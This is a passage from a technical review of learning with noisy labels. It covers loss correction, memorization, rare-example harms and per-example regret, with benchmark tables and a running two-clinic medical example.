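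This construction allows the recorded class at that one point to be wrong every time. Im and Grigas give an example with milder noise, where e₊(x) + e₋(x) stays below 1 everywhere, and some error still remains however large the dataset.

The matching upper bound is for plain training. If the model class contains the best classifier for the noisy labels, the expected excess risk is at most

ε + Õ((1/κ)√(V/n))

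where V measures the complexity of the class and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The permanent term is ε instead of (K − 1)ε/K. The difference arises because a learner that knew which region had the weak signal could guess at random there and sometimes be right. Apart from this gap, constants and logarithms, no method has a better worst-case guarantee than ignoring the noise.

The result divides the feature space into regions by the strength of the signal. Wherever the signal is positive, adding records leads plain training to the right answer, though slowly if the signal is weak. Where the signal is zero, as in group B of the running example, no number of records is enough. A developer who has only the records cannot tell which region a patient belongs to. Even an ε of 5% could consist of every patient in one small group.

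The worst-case bound does not apply to a developer who knows the two clinics' noise rates. As with group B, knowing the rates is enough to make the best decision for every patient, including those with zero signal.

### When ignoring the noise is enough

Zhu and colleagues also show that plain training has no permanent error exactly when the most common recorded label is the most probable true class at every x.

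If the features fully determine the true class, the requirement is that at every x, each class keeps its own label more often than it receives any one wrong label. The noise rates can otherwise vary with x in any way. With ten classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine, almost 90% of the labels can be wrong and still meet this requirement.

If the features leave some doubt about the class, the requirement is much stricter. At each x, every class must have the same noise rate, below (K − 1)/K, and the wrong labels must be spread evenly over the other classes. The rate may still differ from one x to another. If the first clinic flipped 20% of labels in both directions and the second flipped 40%, the noisy posteriors for the patients with a 60% risk would be 0.56 and 0.52, and plain training would still make the best decision for every patient. Noise that varies between people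 therefore does not by itself mislead plain training, but lopsided noise on uncertain cases can, and missed diagnoses in medical records can easily be of this kind.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, calculate similar limits, which they call tipping points. For uniform noise over K classes, the tipping point is (K − 1)/K. If each class's wrong labels are split equally among only s other classes, the tipping point is s/(s + 1), which is 50% when s = 1.

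Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy can fall suddenly as label noise increases. They trained a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 99.3% with clean labels. Under uniform noise, it was 98.8% with 70% of labels wrong and 95.5% with 80% wrong. With 90% wrong, it fell to 10.1%, which is no better than chance.

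### Human labels on CIFAR images

Artificial uniform noise is the easiest case for this approach. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N are a harder test because their label errors are mistakes made by people who relabeled the CIFAR images. About 40% of the labels are wrong in CIFAR-100N and in the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N. The first three rows below come from *ε-Softmax* (2025) and the others from Zhu and colleagues. ProMix is a 2023 method that tries to make the most of the correctly labeled examples.

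| Method | CIFAR-10N, noisiest version | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of a network | 77.7% | 55.5% |
| Forward correction | 79.8% | 57.0% |
| Peer loss | 82.0% | 57.6% |
| ProMix | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| Linear classifier, features learned from CIFAR images without labels | 87.8% | 58.0% |
| Linear classifier, DINOv2 features | 95.7% | 83.2% |
| Linear classifier, DINOv2 features, clean labels | 99.3% | 92.9% |

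Forward correction and peer loss help a little, although neither has a guarantee for this noise. The linear classifier on DINOv2 features makes no correction for the noise and does far better. In 2024 it set the record on every version except the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels. Much of its advantage comes from the images outside CIFAR that DINOv2 was trained on. With features learned only from CIFAR images, the same method scores well below ProMix.

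Zhu and colleagues estimate that the signal is zero for at most 4% of images in the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, even though its noise rate is 40%. They compared the predictions of a linear classifier trained on clean labels with those of one trained on noisy labels. The drop in accuracy from 99.3% to 95.7% fits this estimate but is not separate evidence, because it comes from the same kind of comparison. A clear photograph nearly determines its class, so this task comes close to meeting the first of the two conditions above, while patients in group B of the running example are far from meeting it.

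Ignoring the noise also requires a model too simple to fit individual labels. When Zhu and colleagues then trained all of a smaller DINOv2 network, accuracy rose from 96.1% to 98.2% with clean labels but fell from 91.1% to 67.4% with the noisiest human labels.

Researchers still use CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, but results depend heavily on what the network learned beforehand. In *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025), the best of nine training methods reached 62.2% on CIFAR-100N, about 21 points below a linear classifier on DINOv2 features. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) started from pretrained networks and trained them until they had fitted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. Removing the labels their method flagged as suspect and training again raised accuracy in all 22 noisy settings,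 by 11.5 points on average. Little room for improvement remains on CIFAR-10N, where accuracy with DINOv2 features on the less noisy versions is within 0.7 points of the accuracy with clean labels. On CIFAR-100N, the gap is still almost 10 points.

### Which examples carry the errors

Under the class-conditional model, label errors depend only on the true class, so every picture of a cat has the same chance of a wrong label. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which introduced CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, tested this model by comparing the human errors in CIFAR-100N with artificial errors generated from the class alone. The test rejected the model for the dataset as a whole, although the errors in about 50 of the 100 classes were consistent with it.

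Other evidence supports this. CIFAR-10H, one of the datasets that Li and colleagues use, contains several people's judgments of each image. A randomly chosen annotator is wrong on 5.1% of images overall, but on some images more than 10% of annotators are wrong. In CIFAR-100N, 35% of the wrong labels are from the same broad category as the true class. Chew and colleagues list poor resolution, hidden objects and cluttered scenes among the image features that mislead even careful annotators.

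The damage done by wrong labels depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. In the running example, the clinic's errors affect 21.3% of all records, and a model trained on them without correction is wrong for 26.7% of people. Suppose instead that the only errors were in group A, where half of the ill people had a negative record. Then 15% of all records would be wrong, but the group's noisy posterior would be 0.45. A model trained without correction would classify the whole group as healthy, and its overall error rate would be 46.7%.

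Oyen and colleagues found this pattern in simulations. They trained a small neural network on up to ten overlapping clusters of points and varied which points were mislabeled. Accuracy fell most when the wrong labels were on the points that most clearly belonged to their class, and it fell substantially even when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong. Annotators are more likely to err on ambiguous cases, so this worst case is not typical of human mistakes. But counting untested patients as healthy can produce it, because even the clearest cases get a negative label when nobody orders the test.

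On real images the effect was less consistent. Oyen and colleagues flipped CIFAR-10 labels to one of two visually similar classes, with a probability that depended either on the class alone or on both the class and the image. They tested four existing methods, none of which corrects the loss with T.

| Method | 40% wrong, by class | 40% wrong, by image | 60% wrong, by class | 60% wrong, by image |
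|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanLab | 86.3% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 56.9% |
| MixUp | 86.3% | 78.3% | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 82.7% | 77.7% | 42.9% | 33.7% |
| Co-Teaching | 71.3% | 67.8% | 43.3% | 35.1% |

With 20% of labels wrong, results under class-based and image-based noise differed by only about a point. When 60% were wrong and all the wrong labels of a class went to a single other class, image-based noise was less harmful for all four methods. At that rate, class-based noise makes every image more likely to get the wrong label than the right one, while image-based noise can leave some images with less than a 50% chance of a wrong label.

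In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) create label errors with known causes. They degrade an image, for example by reducing its contrast until a dog resembles a black cat, and have a pool of classifiers label it. Co-Teaching and another popular method, DivideMix, failed on some of these datasets in ways that did not appear at similar noise rates when the errors came from less reliable classifiers. The noise rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a method will work.

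### Groups that correction helps less

*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested whether methods designed for noisy labels protect groups equally. The experiment divided CIFAR-10 images into two classes and two groups, with 30% of the images in the minority group. For three methods, including DivideMix and a robust loss, it measured calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Calibration held up in the majority group while fewer than 25% of labels were wrong, but in the minority group it was sensitive to even low rates of label error.

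*Fairness Improves Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data* (2023) studied how much small subpopulations influence a model's performance when 20% of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. Their influence was unequal under ordinary training, and also under forward correction and peer loss.

Noise can also affect diagnoses unequally. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) artificially corrupted X-ray labels and trained models from different sets of pretrained weights. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Models trained from DINOv3 weights did best with clean labels. With 40% noise they kept 86.3% of their AUROC, while models trained from older weights, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, kept 93.5% and overtook them. An average over diagnoses would hide most of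 the difference for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where the DINOv3 models lost 33.9 points and the ImageNet models lost 1.2.

Forcing a model to treat groups alike does not necessarily repair the harm. *GFLC* (2025), a paper on correcting labels in biased datasets, cites earlier experiments in which such constraints, applied to noisy labels, reduced accuracy for groups whose own labels were unaffected. In the two-clinic example, the best classifier is wrong for 40% of patients at each clinic, but it disagrees with 42% of the records at the first and 46% at the second. A developer who saw that gap might try to adjust the classifier to close it, even though the gap comes only from errors in the records.

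Using a separate noise rate for each group removes this kind of error if the rates are accurate and do not vary within the group. Small groups are still at a disadvantage, because Liu shows that loss correction often fails on examples that are rare in the training data.

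## Finite data: memorization and rare examples

A network that trains long enough to fit every label loses the benefit of loss correction, even when T is known exactly. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) tested forward correction with the true T on noisy versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training ran for 800 epochs, or passes through the data, instead of the usual 120. Accuracy peaked early, with forward correction ahead of uncorrected training, and then fell until the two were equally poor. Researchers usually blame the weak results of correction methods on errors in the estimated T, but those errors cannot explain this drop because the test used the true matrix.

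The result is consistent with the theorem for forward correction, which holds for the whole population rather than a finite sample. Feng and colleagues attribute the early peak to the tendency of networks to learn general patterns before individual labels.

### Fitting a single label

Suppose a network can tell all its training examples apart, so that it can choose its predicted probabilities p separately for each one. If an example's recorded class is j, its forward-corrected loss is

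−log(Σ_k T_kj p_k)

The sum is a weighted average of the entries in column j of T, with the probabilities as weights. It is largest, and the loss lowest, when all the weight is on the largest entry. The network therefore does best by giving probability 1 to the class most likely to produce the recorded label:

k*(j) = the class k with the largest T_kj

With two classes and e₊ + e₋ below 1, this is always the recorded class. If the clinic's network fits each patient separately, it assigns a probability of 1 to every patient's recorded class, with or without forward correction. It therefore gives each of the 24 ill people in group B with a negative record a probability of illness of 0.

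The gradient shows how training gets there. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's score for class k is

p_k − q_k, where q_k = T_kj p_k / Σ_i T_ij p_i

q is the target described earlier, the probability of each true class given the recorded class and the model's current prediction. Uncorrected training uses a target of 1 for the recorded class, so forward correction pulls the model less strongly towards that class. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), which also trains a model through T, says this step reduces the risk of overfitting.

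Feng and colleagues call the softening an illusion, because the target moves with the prediction. For a patient in group B with a negative record and a predicted probability of 0.6, the target is 0.375, as before. Once the prediction reaches 0.375, the target falls to 0.194, and once the prediction reaches that, the target falls to 0.088. These three probabilities would be correct after one, two and three independent negative tests, but the network reaches them by counting the same test repeatedly. Positive records balance this effect if everyone in group B shares one prediction, but none offsets it for a patient whom the network fits individually.

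### Accuracy and confidence after memorization

If a share ρ of labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, the largest entry in each column of T is on the diagonal. Forward correction and uncorrected training then memorize the same labels. Feng and colleagues show that the accuracy of both is approximately

(1 − ρ)(1 − δ)

where δ is the average probability that an example does not belong to the most likely class for its features.

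When the noise is lopsided and there are more than two classes, the model can memorize a class other than the recorded one. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with the following matrix.

| True class | Recorded as bird | Recorded as dog | Recorded as cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The largest entries in the three columns belong to bird, bird and dog. A network that fully minimizes the forward-corrected loss would therefore predict bird for anything recorded as a bird or a dog, and dog for anything recorded as a cat. It would correctly classify 95% of birds and 35% of dogs, but no cats. A network that memorized the recorded labels would correctly classify 50% of birds, 40% of dogs and 34% of cats. If the three animals are equally common, forward correction has the higher average accuracy, 43.3% against 41.3%.

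Training may stop before it reaches this point, because the slopes shrink almost to zero whenever the model is nearly certain of any class. A network that fits the recorded label first can therefore get stuck on that label, even if another class would give a lower loss.

In either case the predicted probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the model's confidence is always 100% and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy equals its error rate. For the clinic's own patients, the gap would be 21.3 percentage points, the share of wrong records.

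Predictions would be less accurate for new patients. The accuracy formula compares each prediction with the true label of the same record, which is appropriate when the features determine the class, but in the clinic they do not. Suppose each new patient gets the memorized prediction of the most similar training patient, and the details that distinguish patients within a group are unrelated to the disease. In group B, 36% of new patients would then get a positive prediction and 64% a negative one, regardless of whether they have the disease, and 53% of the predictions would be wrong. The error rate across the three groups would be 38%, compared with only 26.7% for a model that ignored the noise but gave everyone in a group the same prediction.

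### How large the effect is in practice

Feng and colleagues also compared several methods on standard benchmarks. Two of them combine forward correction with a pretrained network and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. One freezes the pretrained network and trains only a linear classifier on its features, while the other trains the whole network.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-100, 50% | CIFAR-100, 90% | Clothing1M |
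|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.8% | 79.4% | 42.7% | 46.7% | 10.1% | 69.0% |
| Forward correction | 86.8% | 79.8% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 10.2% | 69.8% |
| Mixup alone | 95.6% | 87.1% | 52.2% | 57.3% | 14.6% | 71.3% |
| Forward, Mixup, linear classifier | 88.1% | 87.3% | 82.5% | 58.6% | 44.1% | 61.9% |
| Forward, Mixup, whole pretrained network | 95.6% | 88.8% | 68.5% | 64.9% | 16.2% | 72.2% |
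| DivideMix | 96.1% | 94.6% | 76.0% | 74.6% | 31.5% | 74.8% |

Clothing1M is a set of a million clothing images with real label errors. Forward correction alone makes almost no difference in these columns. But it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 87.2% when 40% of labels were flipped to similar classes.

The linear classifier keeps most of its accuracy even when 90% of the labels are wrong, because it is too simple to memorize them. The same simplicity limits it on Clothing1M, where it does 7 points worse than ordinary training of a whole network. The table also does not show how much of the recovery is due to T. As the previous section described, a linear classifier on DINOv2 features reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10 with 80% of labels wrong and no correction. In a separate comparison on pretrained features, however, Feng and colleagues found forward correction more accurate than no correction,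 mainly at high noise rates. It also consistently improved calibration, as one would expect if it mainly improves the predicted probabilities.

Forward correction alone has produced much larger gains in other experiments. When Zhang, Lee and Agarwal reran it with the true T, it beat uncorrected training on CIFAR-10 by up to 32 points. Some of that gain may come from the design of the test. When 65% of cat and dog labels are swapped, dogs are the class most likely to be labeled "cat", so even a network that memorized every training label would swap most of the wrong labels back.

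The fall in accuracy is also milder at ordinary training lengths. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained with the true T on CIFAR-10. With 80% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 68.4% after 200 epochs and 72.0% with early stopping. With half of them wrong, the difference was less than one percentage point. They chose the stopping point using 1,000 images with clean labels. They did not report uncorrected training, so these figures do not show how much of its advantage forward correction kept at the end of training.

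The proposed remedy uses q, the probabilities of the true classes given the record. If the leading class in q differs from the recorded class, the program adds a push towards the leading class. The push is stronger the further that class is ahead of the runner-up. With 80% of labels wrong, the remedy raised accuracy to 75.4%. Because q depends on the model's own prediction, the push can reinforce a mistake. Weighted by strength, 3.2% of the pushes went towards a wrong class with the true T, and 5.1% or 6.8% with an estimated T, depending on the estimator.

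### A lower limit for the training loss

Toner and Storkey start from the fact that no model can predict random label errors. If a model's training loss is lower than the best possible predictor could achieve on new noisy labels, the model has almost certainly memorized some of the errors in its training labels.

One example has two classes, features that determine the true class, and 40% of labels wrong in each class. The best predictor identifies the true class but not which labels are wrong, and its forward-corrected cross-entropy averages 0.673. A model that has memorized the labels can reach −log 0.6, or 0.511, by predicting the recorded class with certainty. Without the correction, it could reach 0. Forward correction therefore puts a lower bound on the loss, but the bound is too low to prevent memorization. With ten classes and the same noise rate, the gap between the two models' losses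 is wider, because the memorizing model still reaches 0.511 while the best predictor's loss is 1.55.

Their solution is to choose a limit B and minimize

| average loss on a batch of examples − B |

While the average is above B, training proceeds as usual. If it falls below B, the sign of the gradient reverses and the program undoes some of the fit. To set B, they assume that the features determine the class and that the errors are spread evenly over the other classes. With c classes and a share ρ of wrong labels this gives

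B = −(1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) − ρ log(ρ / (c − 1))

The formula needs only the overall noise rate, not the full matrix.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, the limit raised the accuracy of forward correction from 75.1% to 82.2%. It raised the accuracy of ordinary cross-entropy from 59.9% to 76.0%, so the limit alone did slightly better than T alone. Across all the losses and datasets that Toner and Storkey tried, the limit helped in 82% of cases. It can reduce accuracy when wrong labels are concentrated in a few similar classes, because B is then too high and training stops too soon. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise of this kind, it reduced the accuracy of ordinary cross-entropy from 42.4% to 34.7%. In later tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the limit worked about as well as early stopping, reaching 71.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 80% of labels were wrong.

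Toner and Storkey warn that their first assumption suits medical data poorly, and the clinic example shows why. With perfectly clean records, the formula would set B to 0, but the best predictor's loss would be 0.44 because group membership leaves so much uncertainty about the disease. A network could memorize a great deal before its loss fell to that limit. With the actual noise, B is 0.518 and the best predictor's loss is 0.523. These values are close only by luck, because ignoring the uncertainty about the disease makes B too low, treating the label errors as evenly spread makes it too high, and the two effects nearly cancel.

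The limit also applies only to an average. A model can satisfy it while fitting some wrong labels exactly and others not at all.

### Where the proof of unbiasedness assumes independence

Memorization also affects backward correction, and Liu traces the problem to the first line of the proof. The proof holds a prediction fixed and averages the corrected loss over the labels that might have been recorded. This step is valid if, given the true class, the prediction does not depend on which label was actually recorded. A network that has memorized the labels violates this condition completely.

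When a model memorizes the records, its corrected loss can be far from its true error rate. In group B, the corrected 0-1 loss is −0.67 for a positive prediction with a positive record and 0 for a negative prediction with a negative record. A model that repeats every record incurs only these two losses, so its average corrected loss is 0.36 × (−0.67), or −0.24. Its true error rate on the same people is 0.24, because 24 of every 100 are ill and have a negative record. The best classifier's corrected loss is 0.40, so training to minimize corrected loss would favor the memorizing model.

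Liu calls this the memorization paradox. The finite-sample bound of Natarajan and colleagues already accounts for it with a term that measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. For a network that can fit any labels, that term does not shrink as the dataset grows, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

### Examples seen only a few times

Liu then asks what loss correction does to a single example that appears l times in the training data. In practice, these could be l nearly identical photographs. All l copies share one true class, but each has its own noisy label, and the label errors are independent. Liu assumes that a memorizing model predicts each class with a probability equal to its share of the l labels. If three of five labels are "cat", the model predicts cat with probability 0.6.

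The average backward-corrected loss over the l labels equals the ordinary loss on a corrected label. With two classes, if a share s of the labels is positive, the corrected share is

(s − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

If the result is below 0 or above 1, Liu replaces it with 0 or 1. Forward correction with cross-entropy has the same solution, because it matches e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋)p to s as closely as it can. For two classes, the single-label result of Feng and colleagues is the case l = 1, where the share s is 0 or 1 and so is the corrected share.

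If both noise rates are 0.4, the corrected share is (s − 0.4)/0.2. A share of 0.52 becomes 0.6 and a share of 0.48 becomes 0.4, so correction exaggerates whatever the majority of the labels indicates. It helps if the majority is right and does harm if the majority is wrong. Liu bounds the probability of each outcome, where e is the noise rate of the example's true class and is below 1/2:

- Correction gives a lower error than memorizing the noisy labels with probability at least 1 − exp(−2l(1/2 − e)²), provided that at least one of the labels is wrong (Theorem 7).
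- It gives a higher error with probability at least (4e(1 − e))^(l/2) / √(2l), provided that at least one of the labels is right (Theorem 8).

The provisos exclude cases where the labels all agree and correction changes nothing. The second formula is unreliable for very small l. At l = 1 and 40% noise it gives 0.69, although the label is wrong with probability 0.40. The table therefore uses exact binomial probabilities for 40% noise in both classes.

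| Times seen | Majority of labels wrong | Average error, memorized labels | Average error, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Correction neither helps nor harms on an example seen once. On examples seen five times, it lowers the average error but makes almost a third of them worse. An example would have to appear almost 70 times to be 95% sure that its majority label is correct, and Theorem 7 would require 150 appearances.

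These errors are for a model whose output varies at random in proportion to the labels. If a user instead takes the class with the larger share, correction with equal noise rates never changes the decision, because the corrected share is above 1/2 exactly when the raw share is. Correction changes only the confidence, and when most of an example's labels are wrong, it makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

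Peer loss goes further, since it pushes predictions all the way to 0 or 1. For a true positive, it pushes the right way if the share of positive labels on that example exceeds the share in the whole dataset. For a large dataset with class-conditional noise, this happens with probability at least

1 − exp(−2l r²(1 − e₊ − e₋)²)

where r is the share of the population in the opposite class (Theorem 11). Liu's published exponent divides by the squared terms, but the inequality behind the proof multiplies by them. Theorem 12 gives a lower bound on the probability that peer loss pushes towards the wrong class, and it is the same expression as in Theorem 8. With balanced classes and 40% noise, peer loss goes wrong with the probabilities in the table's second column: 0.40, 0.32 and 0.15.

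Liu suggests that label smoothing, which mixes each recorded label with an equal share of every class, may be safer for rare examples. If most of an example's labels are wrong, smoothing leaves some probability on the true class, while loss correction takes probability away from it. If most are right, smoothing does worse than loss correction.

### Unequal noise rates

Liu's proof places the turning point at one half for any pair of noise rates, but this holds only when the two rates are equal. It follows from the formula for the corrected share that correction raises the probability of the positive class when

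s > e₋ / (e₊ + e₋)

In the clinic, where e₋ is 0, a single positive record is enough. If a patient with the disease took five tests with independent errors, all five would miss it only 1% of the time. Correction would help in nearly every other case, except when all five tests were positive. It could never make a patient's prediction worse, because a healthy person has no positive records for it to amplify.

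Now suppose e₊ is 0.4 and e₋ is 0.2, so the turning point is one third. Among examples with five labels, correction makes 8% of true positives and 26% of true negatives worse. Under a majority rule we would expect the opposite, because true negatives have fewer wrong labels. But the correction compensates for positives mislabeled as negatives by giving extra weight to every positive label, including the false ones.

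The expected share of positive labels for a true positive is 1 − e₊, which is above the turning point whenever e₊ + e₋ is below 1, even if most of its labels are wrong. With enough appearances, correction can therefore succeed where a majority vote would fail. For example, if e₊ is 0.6 and e₋ is 0.1, true positives have 40% positive labels on average, but the turning point is 14%.

### Better on average, worse for a rare group

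Because of these differences, correction can improve a model's overall error rate while harming a small group. Suppose the noise rates are still 0.4 and 0.2, and 90% of the population consists of common examples, half of them ill, that each appear 25 times in the training data. The other 10% are healthy people with unusual presentations, each of which appears only twice.

| | Memorized labels | Corrected labels |
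|---|---|---|
| Common examples | 30% wrong | 9% wrong |
| Rare healthy examples | 20% wrong | 28% wrong |
| Everyone | 29% wrong | 11% wrong |

The harm comes from rare examples with one positive and one negative label. Correction raises their predicted probability of illness from 0.5 to 0.75. This is reasonable when nothing else is known about a person, because this pair of labels is more likely for an ill person (0.6 × 0.4) than for a healthy one (0.2 × 0.8). If half of the people in the rare group were ill, the group's average error would fall slightly, from 30% to 28%. The error rises here because everyone in the group is healthy, and two labels per person are too few to show that.

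An engineer who watched only the overall error rate would conclude that loss correction had clearly succeeded. Liu proves that the error from memorizing an example's wrong labels grows with the number of times the example appears, so common examples account for most of the total error. Correction also works best on these examples. In a dataset of n examples, a mistake on an example seen once adds an error of order 1/n. Liu is most concerned about cases where the rare examples come from a historically disadvantaged population.

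### More labels for the same example

Liu recommends collecting more labels for rare examples, where labels are scarce. Feng and colleagues trace part of the problem to a lack of information. They prove that a noisy label carries strictly less information about the true probabilities than a clean one, except in special cases such as noise that only renames the classes. More labels can supply the missing information, but a different loss cannot recover it.

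One experiment gave each CIFAR-10 image between one and ten noisy labels and compared correction using the true noise transition matrix T with an ideal form of sample selection, which discards every wrong label and keeps every right one. As the number of labels rose, correction's accuracy improved steadily and approached that of ideal selection. Correction also had a markedly lower calibration error. Ideal selection is a demanding standard because no real selection method is perfect, but correction also had the advantage of the true matrix.

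The benefit of repeated labels depends on their accuracy. If each label is wrong 40% of the time, using five labels instead of one lowers the chance of a wrong majority only from 40% to 32%. If each is wrong 20% of the time, the chance falls from 20% to 6%, and with 25 labels it is below 0.1%. These figures assume independent errors. Extra labels help much less when a confusing image misleads every reader.

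### Learning from similar examples

Both analyses leave out much of how neural networks generalize, so they describe training examples much better than new ones. Feng and colleagues assume that the training set contains every possible input exactly once, each with a single label. Under that assumption, a network that had memorized CIFAR-10 with 80% of its labels wrong would be right about 20% of images at most. Yet in their benchmark comparison, uncorrected training reached 62.9% accuracy on test images at that noise rate. The network has no memorized labels for test images, so it relies partly on patterns that many training images share.

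Full memorization is also an extreme case that requires a flexible network and long training. The results for early stopping and linear classifiers show that engineers can avoid much of it. If a network only partly fits the individual labels, its predictions will fall between the clean posterior and the recorded label.

Liu's analysis assumes that the examples are nearly unrelated, so that a model's prediction for x depends mainly on the labels of x itself. Liu considers this plausible when there are enough distinct examples for the network to separate them. He also expects the main results to hold for a network that does not reproduce the label shares exactly, as long as it ranks the classes in the same order. But networks usually give similar predictions for similar images. If an unusual X-ray appears only once but resembles 24 others with the same diagnosis, the network may in effect have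 25 labels for it. At 40% noise, the chance that most of those labels are wrong would be closer to 0.15 than to the 0.40 for a single label.

How often something appears in the data is therefore only a rough guide to the risk. The risk is highest for an example with few labels of its own and no similar examples the network can learn from. But similar examples can also cause errors. If a rare disease looks like a common one on an X-ray, the network will tend to give it the common disease's label, even if every label in the dataset is correct.

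## Why the guarantees do not say which predictions are wrong

Suppose the clinic in the running example knows T exactly, its noise is class-conditional, and it has unlimited records. Its corrected training then finds the best classifier, which predicts positive for groups A and B and negative for C. A doctor picks one patient from the training data and asks whether the model is right about that patient.

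For most patients, the clinic can answer only with a probability. A negative record belongs either to a healthy person or to an ill person whom the test missed, so someone with a true risk of η and a negative record is ill with probability

0.4η / (0.4η + 1 − η)

A positive record always belongs to an ill person, because e₋ is 0. The table applies this to 100 people from each group.

| Group and record | People | Truly ill | Prediction | Wrong predictions |
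|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 54 | 54 | positive | 0 |
| A, negative | 46 | 36 | positive | 10 |
| B, positive | 36 | 36 | positive | 0 |
| B, negative | 64 | 24 | positive | 40 |
| C, positive | 6 | 6 | negative | 6 |
| C, negative | 94 | 4 | negative | 4 |

The classifier is wrong about 60 of the 300 people, which is the 20% error rate that the guarantee promises. Six of these mistakes are easy to find, because the six people in group C with a positive record are certainly ill and the classifier calls them healthy. But the clinic cannot be sure about any of the 204 people with a negative record. In group B, the prediction for someone with a negative record is more likely to be wrong than right. The classifier still predicts positive for these people because it sees only their group, and most of the group is ill.

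### One draw of the noise

Nagaraj and colleagues analyze this problem through the noise draw, the actual pattern of label flips in a dataset. They write it as a list with one entry per example, 1 if the label flipped and 0 if it did not. Anyone who knew the list could recover every true label, but the clinic has only the records. The guarantees for loss correction hold on average over all the lists the noise could have produced.

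Averaging corrected losses over more people gives a more accurate estimate of the error rate. If the best classifier makes 40 mistakes on 100 people in group B, the sum of the corrected losses in a single noise draw is typically off by about 6, which is 6 percentage points. With 10,000 people, the estimated error rate is typically off by only 0.6 percentage points. But a person in this group with a negative record has a 37.5% chance of being ill whether the clinic has 100 records or 10,000.

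Nagaraj and colleagues compare two kinds of mistake to describe what happens to individuals. An actual mistake is a prediction that differs from the true label. An anticipated mistake is a prediction that looks wrong during training, normally because it differs from the recorded label. Regret occurs when a prediction looks right but is wrong, or looks wrong but is right.

They use "overreliance" for the case where a wrong prediction looks right, because a doctor may trust it. When a correct prediction looks wrong, a doctor may ignore good advice. Susceptibility is the share of examples whose labels could be wrong, given the features and the record. In the clinic it is 68%, the share of records that are negative.

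The word "regret" comes from online learning, where it reflects random events that nobody could foresee, whereas here the random events are in the past and nobody can reconstruct them. *Attributing Mistakes to Individuals under Label Noise*, an earlier workshop paper by Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, used the word for errors that come from a single noise draw.

### Why every model has the same regret

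Proposition 3 of the later paper states that the expected regret for an example is the probability that its label flipped, given its features and its record:

E[regret | x, ỹ] = P(Y ≠ Ỹ | x, ỹ)

If the recorded label decides what looks like a mistake, the proof needs only two cases. When the label did not flip, the recorded and true labels are the same, so a prediction that looks right is right and one that looks wrong is wrong. When the label flipped, the prediction matches exactly one of the two labels, so appearance and truth disagree. Regret therefore occurs exactly when the label flipped. (The published proof takes a longer route and has a slip in one coefficient, which does not affect the result.)

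This argument does not depend on the model. In the clinic, 21.3% of labels are wrong, so regret is 21.3% for the best classifier, for the uncorrected model and for a model that tosses a coin. The two-case argument requires two classes. With more classes, the flip rate is only an upper limit on regret. For example, if a dog has the label "cat" and the model predicts "fox", the prediction looks wrong and is wrong, so there is no regret despite the flip.

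Correction can still change which kind of regret occurs.

| Share of all people in the clinic's data | Uncorrected model | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction looks right but is wrong | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| Prediction looks wrong but is right | 12.0% | 20.0% |
| Regret | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| True error rate | 26.7% | 20.0% |

The difference comes from the 24 ill people in group B whose records are negative. The uncorrected model follows the records and wrongly predicts that these people are well, while the best classifier correctly predicts that they are ill. A doctor who judges the models by the records will therefore accept fewer wrong predictions from the best classifier, but will mistake more of its correct predictions for errors.

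A model with low overreliance can still be bad. If the clinic predicted positive for everyone, no wrong prediction could look right, because every positive record is correct. Overreliance would be zero, but 46.7% of the predictions would be wrong.

### Five clinical datasets

Nagaraj and colleagues measured these quantities on five medical datasets. Two concern patients with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood. The others concern deaths in intensive care, the survival of seriously ill hospital patients, and deaths within five years of a lung cancer diagnosis. They treated the existing labels as true, then flipped 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels and none of the negative ones, which is the same kind of noise as the clinic's. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each noisy dataset, either ignoring the noise or using the backward correction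 of Natarajan and colleagues with the correct noise rates.

The next table shows the logistic regressions at the 40% rate. The errors are measured against the true labels of patients in the training data.

| Dataset | True error, noise ignored | True error, corrected | Regret, both | Overreliance, noise ignored | Overreliance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, eICU database | 41.0% | 24.3% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 7.9% |
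| Shock, MIMIC database | 34.9% | 20.1% | 19.8% | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Lung cancer | 43.0% | 31.1% | 19.7% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
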